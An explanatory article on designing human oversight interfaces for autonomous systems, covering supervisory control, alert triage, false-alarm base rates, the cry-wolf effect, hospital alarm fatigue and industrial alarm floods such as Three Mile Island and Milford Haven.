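# Human oversight interfaces for autonomous systems: alert triage, explanation, and the separation of seeing from acting

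## What is an oversight interface, and what does its operator do?

An oversight interface is the set of displays, alerts, explanations and response options through which a person supervises an autonomous system. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include the automation in a nuclear power plant, an aircraft's autopilot, a fleet of robotaxis and an AI agent, which is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a database. The operator is the person whose job is to watch the system and respond to it. Some operators can stop or redirect the system, while others can only watch it and phone someone.

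*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using a system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when their judgement, a set criterion or the law calls for it. On this account, oversight is deliberate only if it is someone's assigned job and they are trained for it, so staff glancing at a wall screen in passing would not count.

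### One alert in a warehouse

In a hypothetical warehouse, sixty wheeled robots carry shelves of goods to packing stations. Software plans the routes, and each robot steers around small obstacles by itself. One operator sits at a desk with a map of the floor, a list of alerts and a panel of details for each robot. At ten past two, a new alert appears: robot 17 has stopped in aisle 6.

That line is an alert, a signal that something may need a person's attention. Plants, hospitals and airlines call it an alarm. The operator has to notice it, which is easy in a quiet hour but much harder when eleven other lines have arrived in the same minute. The operator then has to understand what happened. The panel shows a full battery, a healthy motor and an obstruction in front of the robot, and the camera shows a burst carton with bottles all over the floor.

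The operator has to judge whether the alert matters. Robot 17's load can wait until evening, but four robots have queued behind it, and two of them carry goods for a truck that leaves at three. If the robot had only paused to let another robot pass, the alert would have been a false alarm, one raised when nothing needed attention, and the operator could have closed it. Alert triage is deciding which alerts to examine, in what order, and which to close.

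Next the operator works out who should act. The warehouse has already delegated some decisions, so the robots may go around small obstacles without asking, and the operator may reroute any robot. Only the floor supervisor may send a person into an aisle, because the robots there have to stop first. Command authority, the technical and organisational power to change what a system does, is therefore split between the operator and the supervisor. The operator reroutes the four waiting robots and calls the supervisor about the bottles. That call is an escalation, which means passing a decision to someone with more authority or expertise. The software had already escalated once, when it found no way past the carton and referred the problem to a person. Last, the operator records the time, the cause and what everyone did. Someone reading those records a month later may find that one supplier's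 cartons keep bursting.

Real operators work in much the same way. Stanton (1991), in *Alarm information in fault diagnosis*, used interviews, questionnaires and observation to find out what operators do with alarms, and identified six stages: observe, accept (acknowledge the alarm), analyse, investigate, correct and monitor. The warehouse story skipped the last stage, in which a careful operator would check that the rerouted robots reached the truck. Stanton's list has no stage for deciding who acts or for keeping a record. Gaube and colleagues cover both. In their scheme, an overseer who cannot deal with a risk can flag it to another layer of the organisation, such as the developers, and their template for planning oversight includes recording the reasons for each decision so that others can audit it.

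Stanton also found that the stages need different information, and that some of these needs may conflict. For example, a short flashing line helps an operator notice an alarm but does little to help them investigate it. In *Alarm-initiated activities*, Stanton and Baber similarly questioned whether the scrolling text lists that control rooms were adopting suited every part of the work. In *Alarm initiated activities*, Stanton (1994) attributed the problem to industrial alarm systems being designed to detect single events while neglecting what those events meant for the operator's task, just as "Robot 17 has stopped" reports the stoppage but doesn't mention the truck.

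Oversight can fail at any step. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the person detects it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, the operator also needs the permission, skill and willingness to act, and the action has to be feasible at that moment. For example, an operator who fully understands the spill still can't reroute the truck if every other aisle is full.

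### Supervisory control

The operator in the warehouse never steers a robot. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) defined it strictly in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council. Under their definition, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself senses the world, acts on it and senses the result. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff, who turn a supervisor's general directions into detailed actions and then summarize what happened for the supervisor. The simplest case in the report is an elevator operator who sees a late passenger and presses the "door open" button, overriding the automatic closing.

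The supervisor's work is a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring what it does, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience. The steps repeat at different speeds. Small adjustments happen all the time during monitoring, interventions lead to new instructions after a longer interval, and lessons take longest to reach the next plan. Thomas Sheridan, the engineer most closely associated with the idea, drew up more than one version of the list. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) treats discovering that the machine has failed or finished as a separate function, and Sheridan's *Automation* lists diagnosis separately. The alert from aisle 6 involves only the middle of the cycle, while its record is part of the learning step.

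Sheridan also distinguished two kinds of computer in a supervised system. One communicates with the person in terms a person can use. The others, often many of them, each run a particular task close to the machinery. In the warehouse, the fleet software at the desk is the first kind and the controllers aboard the robots are the second. An oversight interface is the visible side of the first kind. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the supervisor sees and acts only through that computer, and so may not know whether the machinery below is checking the results of its own actions. A mark on the map that reads "shelf delivered" could mean that a sensor detected the shelf at the packing station, or only that the software sent the command.

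### Approving, watching and reviewing

People can supervise an autonomous system in three ways, and most workplaces mix them.

A person can oversee an autonomous system in three ways. In the first, usually called "human in the loop", the system proposes each action and waits for the person to approve it. In the second, "human on the loop", the person watches while the system acts and can intervene. In the third, the person reads the records of what the system did and changes its settings, its training or the rules around it. Prove AI's *Four arrangements, one name* relays similar definitions of the first two from a 2026 survey of AI in finance by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The survey's remaining label, "human out of the loop", means full autonomy and doesn't specify whether anyone reads the records later.

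Approval can prevent a mistake before it happens, but it slows the fleet. If each of the sixty robots chooses a turning every ten seconds, the fleet makes 360 choices a minute, and nobody can approve six choices a second. The warehouse might therefore require approval for only one kind of action, such as a robot entering a zone where people are working. Watching lets the fleet run at its own pace but protects only against trouble that the operator notices in time. Review comes too late to change the event under review, but it reveals problems that show up only across many events. Gaube and colleagues give the example of fairness between groups of people, which an overseer can hardly judge from one decision but can judge from many over days or weeks. They treat this longer-term oversight as a separate layer from real-time oversight, with different staff and different powers. For example, a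 radiologist corrects today's faulty report, while a system designer who sees the error rate rising retrains the model.

### Four stages of automation

Different parts of a supervised system's work can be automated to different degrees, so "How automated is it?" is a poor question to ask of the whole system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage completely, partly or not at all, independently of the others. The warehouse example shows two different settings on the same afternoon.

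| Stage | An ordinary trip | The spill in aisle 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Sensors scan the aisle | Sensors detect the obstruction and the camera sends a picture |
| Analysing it | Software finds that a box narrows the aisle | Software finds that four robots are waiting and that one order will be late |
| Choosing | Software picks a path around the box | The operator picks new routes and calls the supervisor |
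| Acting | The robot drives around | The robots follow the operator's commands and a cleaner clears the floor |

A monitoring display can thus automate the first two stages almost entirely and leave choosing and acting to people. This is true even of a read-only display, which shows a system's state but offers no way to change it. Such a display may use a great deal of software to collect readings from sixty robots and work out which order will be late, but that software moves nothing on the warehouse floor.

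The distinction between analysing and choosing is less clear in practice than in the table. A list with robot 17 at the top already steers the operator towards robot 17. If the panel adds "suggested route: aisle 9", the software has begun to choose, even though a person presses the button. Parasuraman and colleagues start from the premise that automation changes what people do and does not simply reduce their work, and this applies to displays too.

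### The ironies of automation

When robots handle every ordinary trip, the operator is left with the rare, hard cases. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and flight decks, that designers who try to eliminate the operator leave that person with whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Automation also removes the daily practice that would prepare the operator for those tasks. Manual skill and knowledge of the plant both fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

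Operators need time to get a sense of the current situation. Bainbridge noted that those who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to see what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm after a quiet period hasn't had that preparation, and has to act on very little information or take time to find out more.

Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm system therefore has to do the monitoring, but someone still has to notice when it fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual control in every shift or, where that is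 unrealistic, practice on a simulator. The best automated systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

Bainbridge reasoned from a review of other people's studies, with cases from industry and aviation in the 1970s and early 1980s. The argument has lasted, and *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three domains to identify where the ironies persisted. Bainbridge allowed for an exception where alarms are frequent, because operators then get plenty of practice. The sixty robots may well keep their operator in training, but they cause a different shortage.

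### One person, many agents

Suppose an operator oversees 60 robots, each robot raises one alert an hour, and each alert takes a minute to settle. The operator is then busy for the whole hour and has no time to look at anything that has not raised an alert. It is much easier to add robots than to find more operator time to oversee them, and if the fleet doubles, half the alerts go unanswered even though the robots work as well as before.

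AI agents put more strain on an operator's attention. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) argues that as agents run continuously, a person's role shifts from giving commands to supervising, and that someone who can follow one agent in detail cannot follow hundreds. The operator then has to decide which agents, and which of their actions, to examine. Foster's argument is conceptual, and he doesn't estimate how many agents one person can supervise. The limit is probably lower for agents than for warehouse robots, because an operator can spot a stuck robot at a glance as a motionless dot on a map. An agent that has spent three hours changing a database leaves a long sequence of decisions, which take time to read, and any of them may matter.

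Designers have four main tools for making good use of an operator's attention. Displays determine what the operator can see without searching. Ranking puts some alerts first and hides or groups the rest, which is necessary when real problems are so rare that even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Explanations describe in plain language what has happened and why it may matter, so the operator doesn't have to work it out from sensor readings. Rules specify when the system must stop and ask a person a question, and who may answer it.

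Sheridan and Hennessy described much of this in 1984. Ideally, they wrote, the system would give supervisors all the information a decision needs and no more, present it in the most understandable form, alert them to conditions that may need attention, and suggest courses of action or set out the likely results of each. Their list does not settle what the operator may then do to the machine. The warehouse had to decide that before robot 17 stopped. It let the operator reroute robots, but only the floor supervisor could send someone into an aisle.

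## Why do operators miss the alert that matters?

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to a reactor's steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, as designed, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure. The valve should have closed almost at once, but it stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for two hours and 22 minutes while the operators believed it had closed. By the time they shut a backup valve, the top of the core was above the water and the fuel was overheating.

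More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes of the accident at Three Mile Island. The President's Commission that investigated it found that the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. The printer that listed the alarms ran more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. Craig Faust, one of the two operators in the control room, later told investigators, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." Burns and Roe, which engineered the plant, had recognised during design that too many alarms would be a danger, but never resolved the problem.

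Eleven minutes into the accident, at least one alarm gave a clear sign of a leak: it signalled high water in the sump of the containment building. The operators did not connect the water with the valve. They later switched off the sump pumps because they did not know where the water was coming from and did not want to pump it outside.

Staff at the plant were also used to seeing alarms lit. A shift supervisor testified to the President's Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 lit, so a lit alarm did not seem urgent. Staff had become used to high temperatures in the drain pipe below the relief valve, too. Procedures required them to close the backup valve when the pipe passed 130°F, but the pipe had been well above that for weeks and nobody had closed the valve. When the pipe grew hotter still on the morning of the accident, the crew explained the reading away.

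The indicator light for the relief valve misled them in a different way. The plant had added it a year earlier, after the valve stuck open in another incident, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close, and nothing displayed the valve's actual position. According to the President's Commission, the operators relied on the light and did not heed other indications. The "shelf delivered" mark on the warehouse map could have the same weakness.

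It is hard to say how much the alarms contributed to the accident. The Commission listed poor training first among the things that confused the operators, then unclear procedures. For *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (1980), Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues built a full-scale mock-up of the control panels from photographs and had the crew walk through what they did in the first 150 minutes. They found that the alarm panels had no colour coding or order of priority, and that a short operator standing at the front panels could not see 26% of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels. They blamed the equipment design, the way information was presented, the procedures and the training, rather than deficiencies in the operators themselves. A better-trained crew might have understood the sump alarm despite the noise. US regulators later required a compact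 safety display in control rooms, but a new display does not reduce the number of false alarms, which has a separate cause.

### Rare problems make most alerts false

Suppose a monitoring program checks 10,000 events a day, such as robot trips, logins to a company network or steps taken by AI agents. Ten of them are real problems, so the base rate, or share of events that are real problems, is 0.1%. The program detects 95% of the real problems and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless events. Each day it raises about 9.5 true alerts (95% of 10) and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,990). An operator who opens an alert therefore has about a 9% chance of finding a real problem. This percentage is called the program's precision.

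In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate,

precision = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Harmless events outnumber real problems by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on harmless events produces more alerts than all the real problems do. The table gives daily figures for the same 10,000 events under different assumptions.

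| Change to the example | True alerts | False alerts | Missed problems | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 9% |
| The program detects every real problem | 10 | 100 | 0 | 9% |
| Only five real problems occur | 4.8 | 100 | 0.2 | 5% |
| A better detector cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1% | 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 49% |
| The same detector with a stricter threshold, also 0.1% | 8.1 | 10 | 1.9 | 45% |

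Perfect detection hardly improves precision, while a tenfold cut in the false-alarm rate raises it to 49%. In the third row, engineers fix half of the underlying faults, which makes the system safer but lowers the precision of its alerts, even though the detector is unchanged.

Even people who depend on this calculation at work are bad at it. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation on how operators use fallible aids, describes a 1998 experiment by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer in which 48 physicians worked out how likely a patient who tested positive for a disease was to have it. They got the answer right in 10% of cases when the information was given as probabilities and in 46% when the same information was given as counts of patients. An interface that shows operators "about 9 of today's 110 alerts will be real" is therefore likely to help them more than one that reports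 a detection rate of 95%.

### Moving the threshold

Many detectors score each event and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Signal detection theory models these scores as two overlapping bell curves, one for harmless events and another, centred on a higher score, for real problems. The distance between the centres, measured in standard deviations, is the detector's sensitivity, written *d′*. Lowering the threshold catches more real problems but also produces more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. Only a detector with a larger *d′* can reduce both misses and false alarms at once.

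This explains the last two rows of the table. If both curves have the same width, the original program has a *d′* of about 4. Schuler describes a *d′* of 0 as chance performance and 5 as nearly perfect. This is therefore a very good detector, but more than nine in ten of its alerts are false. Raising its threshold until only 0.1% of harmless events trigger an alert lowers its detection rate from 95% to about 81%. It then misses nearly two real problems a day instead of one every two days. Keeping detection at 95% at that false-alarm rate would take a *d′* of about 4.7.

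The right alarm threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A missed cardiac arrest is far worse than an unnecessary walk to the bedside, and manufacturers deliberately set patient monitors to tolerate many false alarms, according to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023). But weighing each false alarm separately leaves out its effect on later responses. A nurse who has already answered twenty false alarms may not answer the next alarm.

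*From Sentiment to Signal* (2026), which discusses AI monitoring in critical care, recommends that a clinical team agree on an alert budget, based on what the staff can tolerate, before anyone trains the model. In its worked example, the model scores the patients in a 20-bed unit six times a day, producing 120 scores. If the staff will tolerate two alerts a day and want at least one in three to be worth acting on, the model may flag no more than 1.7% of the scores, with a precision of at least 33%. The budget makes the staff's limit explicit, but it cannot improve the model. If the model can meet the budget only by missing too many patients, the hospital shouldn't use it.

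### Crying wolf and trusting silence

Operators tend to act when an alert sounds, which the researcher Joachim Meyer called compliance, and to do nothing when the system is silent or reports that all is well, which he called reliance. At Three Mile Island, operators had reason to comply less because of the permanently lit alarms, and reason to rely on the valve light, which gave a false all-clear. If the two tendencies were fully independent, false alarms would reduce only compliance, and missed problems would reduce only reliance.

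Experiments support this only in part. Dixon and Wickens (2006) had participants fly simulated missions while watching gauges for system failures, with an aid that was right about two-thirds of the time. When the aid's errors were false alarms, participants did worse at monitoring the gauges. When its errors were misses, they did worse at their other tasks, presumably because they had to keep checking the gauges themselves. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) compared four groups, which had no aid, a perfect aid, an aid whose only errors were false alarms, or an aid whose only errors were misses. Both faulty aids were right 60% of the time. Misses reduced reliance, as expected, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. The false-alarm group also did worse on a separate tracking task than the group with no aid.

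Other results suggest the opposite. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, gave student pilots an aid for spotting air traffic conflicts. The pilots performed better when it gave four false alarms for every miss than when the two errors were equally common. In a simulated chemical plant, Gérard and Manzey (2010) found that people were more sensitive to misses than to false alarms. Which error does more harm seems to depend on the task, what else the person has to do and how easily they can check.

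The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to ignore alerts after many false ones. The clearest demonstration is four laboratory experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014), again with a simulated chemical plant and a second task to keep people busy. The experiments kept the detector the same and varied only the base rate, which moved precision from 10% to 90%. In the first experiment, participants could not check alarms. They ignored many alarms when precision was low, and some participants ignored at least nine in ten, but only where precision was 50% or less. In the second experiment, participants could look at the underlying data, and they ignored far fewer alarms. This improvement held when checking took more effort, but weakened in the fourth experiment, where a heavier second task led participants to ignore alarms again.

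An operator who ignores alerts may be making a reasonable decision. If nine in ten alerts are false, checking is impossible and other work is waiting, then answering every alert can be a mistake. Schuler found a similar trade-off in a laboratory task, where participants accepted less accurate threat detection to give more attention to a tracking task. Schuler also pooled 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once, and found that they more often followed alarms without checking as precision rose, and checked more as the aid got worse. But operators can't ignore only the false alerts, because the true ones look the same until someone checks.

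Operators who have come to rely less on a detector may not rely on it more as soon as it improves. In two maritime simulations by Hutchinson and colleagues (2022), participants classified vessels with an aid whose accuracy either stayed at 75% or changed between 55% and 95%. They used the aid much less after its accuracy fell, but were slower to increase their use after it rose. Operators may therefore take some time to respond faster after a control room halves its false alarms.

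### Long watches and rare targets

Operators can miss a problem even when there are no false alarms, because, as Bainbridge described, people can keep their visual attention on a screen where almost nothing happens for only about half an hour. Cutting the number of alerts helps operators who have stopped believing them (the cry-wolf effect), but it doesn't prevent this decline in vigilance.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, an effect separate from the passing of time. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. The usual explanation is that people who seldom find anything become quicker to answer "nothing there". In signal detection terms, they raise their threshold for reporting a target.

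This matters for triage as well as for watching. An operator triaging the 110 alerts in the example must find nine or ten real problems among 100 false ones. The detector has helped greatly by raising the base rate from 0.1% to 9%, but the operator may still close a real alert because the last dozen false alerts looked just like it. A second person who later checked a sample of the closed alerts would reveal such errors better than a measure of how fast the first person cleared the list, which would miss them.

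### When is a bad aid worse than none?

Wickens and Dixon (2007) produced the best-known estimate of the reliability below which an alerting system does more harm than good. They combined 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one, scored each by whether the aid made performance significantly better, significantly worse or neither, and fitted a regression line to the scores. The line crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%. Reliability here means the share of all events that the aid classifies correctly, whether or not it raises an alert.

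Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, reworked this analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The agency wanted to know whether a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft was good enough for more air traffic controllers to use. Controllers generally thought it gave too many false or nuisance alerts. Rein and colleagues dropped studies without a proper comparison, added three others and used the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. With 34 comparisons from 12 studies, they found a similar crossing point of 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%.

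Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid had any negative effect, and both were the simulated-flight experiments by Dixon and Wickens's group described above. Without those two, the data have no crossing point. Rein and colleagues also found no reliable relationship between an aid's precision and its benefit. The 70% figure is therefore a reasonable warning for people who monitor gauges while flying a simulated aircraft, but it isn't a safe limit for hospitals or for people who supervise AI agents.

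Reliability is also misleading when real problems are rare, because a monitor gets credit for every harmless event it ignores. The program with 9% precision classifies 99% of events correctly, but it would score 99.9% if it never raised an alert. Rein and colleagues had this problem with the aircraft tool. Its reliability was above the whole confidence interval when they counted the harmless aircraft pairs it had correctly left alone, and below the interval when they didn't. An operator who hears that a monitor is "99% accurate" should ask how many of yesterday's alerts were real.

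People may also keep depending on an aid after its reliability has fallen so far that they would do better to ignore it, as Wickens and Colcombe noted. So while operators' complaints are useful evidence that an alerting system is bad, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that it works well.

### What hospitals have counted

Intensive care provides the largest body of evidence from real work. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult units in San Francisco for 31 days. The 461 patients generated 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms of six types that warn of abnormal heart rhythms, and judged 88.8% of them false.

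The false-alarm rate varied widely by rhythm. Alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a lethal rhythm, were false 32% of the time, while those for a slow ventricular rhythm were false 97% of the time. One patient accounted for 45% of the alarms the nurses examined. This patient's heart signal was weak in most of the recording leads but adequate in one, which the software did not use. Another patient's monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days, mostly because nobody had adjusted its settings for a known heart condition. Fixing the monitors at a few beds may therefore help more than asking every nurse to pay closer attention.

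A true alarm may also require no action. Drew and colleagues confirmed 502 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Of these, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 lasted the 30 seconds that guidelines set for treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Staff had to pick out these 12 emergencies, in six patients, from 3,861 ventricular tachycardia alarms.

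These numbers show that the alarms were poor, but not how they affected the nurses. The common term "alarm fatigue" (or "alert fatigue" outside hospitals) describes people becoming desensitised by too many alerts, but the evidence for this effect is weaker than the term suggests. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure it and lack evidence on how closely it follows the number of alarms. In one well-known case from 2010, a patient died after several low-heart-rate alarms that no one on the unit recalled hearing. US government investigators attributed this to alarm fatigue. This is plausible, but they inferred the fatigue from the missed alarms, which a busy or badly laid-out ward could also explain.

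Questionnaires measure how tired of alarms people feel. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) surveyed 70 nurses at a German hospital and found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. A sample this small could easily miss a modest difference, but the result does not support the idea that more exposure to alarms means more fatigue.

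*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less severe ones. The researchers estimated that an extra 100 alarms an hour would add less than a second to the response to severe alarms and about 21 seconds to the response to less severe ones. Staff explicitly described the cry-wolf effect in interviews, but this pattern looks more like sensible triage than a general loss of responsiveness. Busy hours also bring more patients, which could slow staff down without any fatigue, and the researchers could not tell which alarms were false.

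### Attempts to reduce the burden

Recent trials have had mixed results. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (Ron, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) studied what happened when an Israeli hospital let nurses, as well as physicians, set the limits that trigger monitor alarms. Observers counted any visible reaction as a response, even a glance at the monitor. The response rate rose from 65% to 69% in the children's intensive care unit but stayed at 50% in the adult unit. Yet 75% of the adult unit's nurses reported more confidence in setting limits, so a survey alone would have made the change look successful there.

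A cheaper intervention did better in Istanbul. In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026) placed a laminated checklist under each monitor in one intensive care unit for 15 days. Response times fell by 15% to 23%, depending on the type of alarm. For the most urgent alarms, the average fell from 13 seconds to 10. Response times in the comparison units hardly changed, although those units had no urgent alarms to compare. The researchers did not assign units at random. They measured performance in one 24-hour observation before the change and one after it, and the nurses knew they were being watched. It is unknown whether the effect lasts once the checklist is no longer new.

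Software can cut the number of alerts more sharply. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (2026) followed 445 patients with implanted heart monitors. After clinics switched on an AI filter, the number of alerts clinicians had to review fell 41%, from 4,261 to 2,509. This saved time, but the count would also fall if the filter were hiding dangerous rhythms. *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM* (2026) reports that, in a simulated intensive care alarm, a neural network reduced the false-alarm rate by 38% compared with simple limits and detected 84.6% of real events. It would therefore miss roughly one real event in seven, and a hospital would have to decide whether the reduction in false alarms justified those misses.

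Reviews of this work are cautious. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) links fewer alarms that need no action to programmes that combine several measures. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) found that such interventions may improve some alarm outcomes, but did not find that combined measures work better than single ones or that the gains last. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out that a quieter unit is no improvement if important signals arrive late or if nurses must watch patients more closely to make up for the missing alarms.

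## How can alerts be filtered, grouped and ranked?

Before an operator sees any alerts, software removes repeats, silences alerts that the system's known state explains, groups those with a common cause and ranks the rest. It then adds background information and sends each alert to someone. Each step saves time but can hide an important alert. Refineries and chemical plants have long dealt with this problem, and their written practices begin with deciding whether an alarm should exist at all.

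### Alarms that call for a response

ISA-18.2, the American standard for managing alarms in process plants, defines an alarm partly by the need for a timely response. Siemens (2021) concludes from this that a plant should not have an alarm if nothing unacceptable would happen when the operator ignored it. "Robot 17 has started charging" would fail this test and belongs in a log. Engineers apply the rule in a review called rationalisation, in which a team goes through the alarms and records the reason for each one.

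The team also gives each alarm a priority, usually based on how bad the consequence would be and how much time the operator has to prevent it. A tank that will overflow in five minutes therefore ranks above an identical tank that will overflow in three hours. About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, because the high-priority label helps operators choose what to handle first only if few alarms have it.

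Plants also have targets for the number of alarms that reach one operator. The main ones come from ISA-18.2 and Publication 191, a guide by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA). The table is based on the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), which combines the two.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes, stable plant | about 1 | more than 2 |
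| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | over 2.5% |
| Alarms active for a long time, such as 24 hours | under 5 (ISA) or under 10 (EEMUA) | more than 20 |

An alarm flood begins when an operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The target of one alarm per ten minutes assumes that an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading recover. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, people can sometimes handle ten in ten minutes, but only briefly and if the alarms are simple.

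These figures come from the 2016 version of ISA-18.2 and the third edition of the EEMUA guide. EEMUA published a fourth edition, *Alarm Systems*, in 2024. According to *Chemical Engineering*, the targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies whose staff sat on the committees. They are therefore sensible conventions rather than measured limits of human attention. The IChemE Safety Centre advises smaller plants and other industries to adjust them.

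### Two alarm floods

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve open. The vessel filled, and the liquid escaped through the relief system into the flare line, which could not handle it. A pipe failed and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded about five hours after the trouble began. Investigators from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, about 25 times the rate at which an alarm flood begins.

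The official summary, HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists excessive alarms as one of several failures. Maintenance was poor, and staff had modified the plant without assessing the consequences and tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. With fewer alarms, the operators might have had time to work out that liquid was entering the vessel and not leaving it, but their display would still have wrongly shown the valve as open.

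Severe alarm floods have continued since the standards appeared. In September 2022, two workers died in a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. AIHA (2024), an association of workplace-health specialists, reported from the official investigation that control-room operators had received more than 3,700 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire, and as many as 281 in one ten-minute period.

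A plant can have a day like that and still come close to its targets, because 1% of a 30-day month is about seven hours. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigated the fire, therefore asked for ISA-18.2 to include targets for the duration, number of alarms and peak rate of each flood. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) records that the standard's publisher intended to comply but had not done so by May 2025. The refinery now tracks every console that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes and reviews each case, according to CSB's *Status Change Summary*.

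### Removing, silencing and grouping alerts

Suppose a loose obstacle sensor on robot 17 makes the same alert appear and clear every few seconds. Plant operators call this a chattering alarm. Software can combine the repeats into one line with a counter, or wait until the condition has lasted five seconds before alerting. The delay also hides real events that end sooner. Combining repeats can hide a second event that looks like the first, such as another carton bursting in aisle 6, so the line should at least show when the latest repeat arrived.

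An alert that has stayed on the list for a day or more is called stale. Some stale alerts are left over from repaired faults and can be removed safely, but others remain because the problem is still there. The CSB found that on the day of the Toledo fire, a high-pressure alarm on a distillation tower sounded continuously for about eight hours, during which the tower's emergency relief valves opened more than once. An alarm that is already sounding cannot signal that conditions have worsened. It is safer to move an old alert off the main list only after someone has recorded why it is still active, and to raise a new one if the reading deteriorates.

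The next step silences alerts that the state of the plant already explains. For example, a pump that staff have switched off for repair will report no flow, and operators don't need an alert about it. According to the consultancy exida, the CSB found that the lack of such "state-based" alarming contributed to a 2018 blowout at an Oklahoma gas well that killed five workers, along with other factors.

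But suppression works only if the software correctly records the state of the equipment. At Toledo, staff treated one unit as bypassed even though gas could still flow through it. Operators on the next shift had nowhere else to put a surge of liquid naphtha, so they sent it into that unit, and it overflowed into a drum that supplied gas to the furnaces. A rule that silenced level alarms in bypassed units would have hidden the overflow. At Milford Haven, a rule that relied on the displayed valve position would also have been wrong.

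Operators can also silence an alarm by hand, which plant staff call shelving. A shelved alarm should return by itself after a set time, since the person who shelved it may have gone home.

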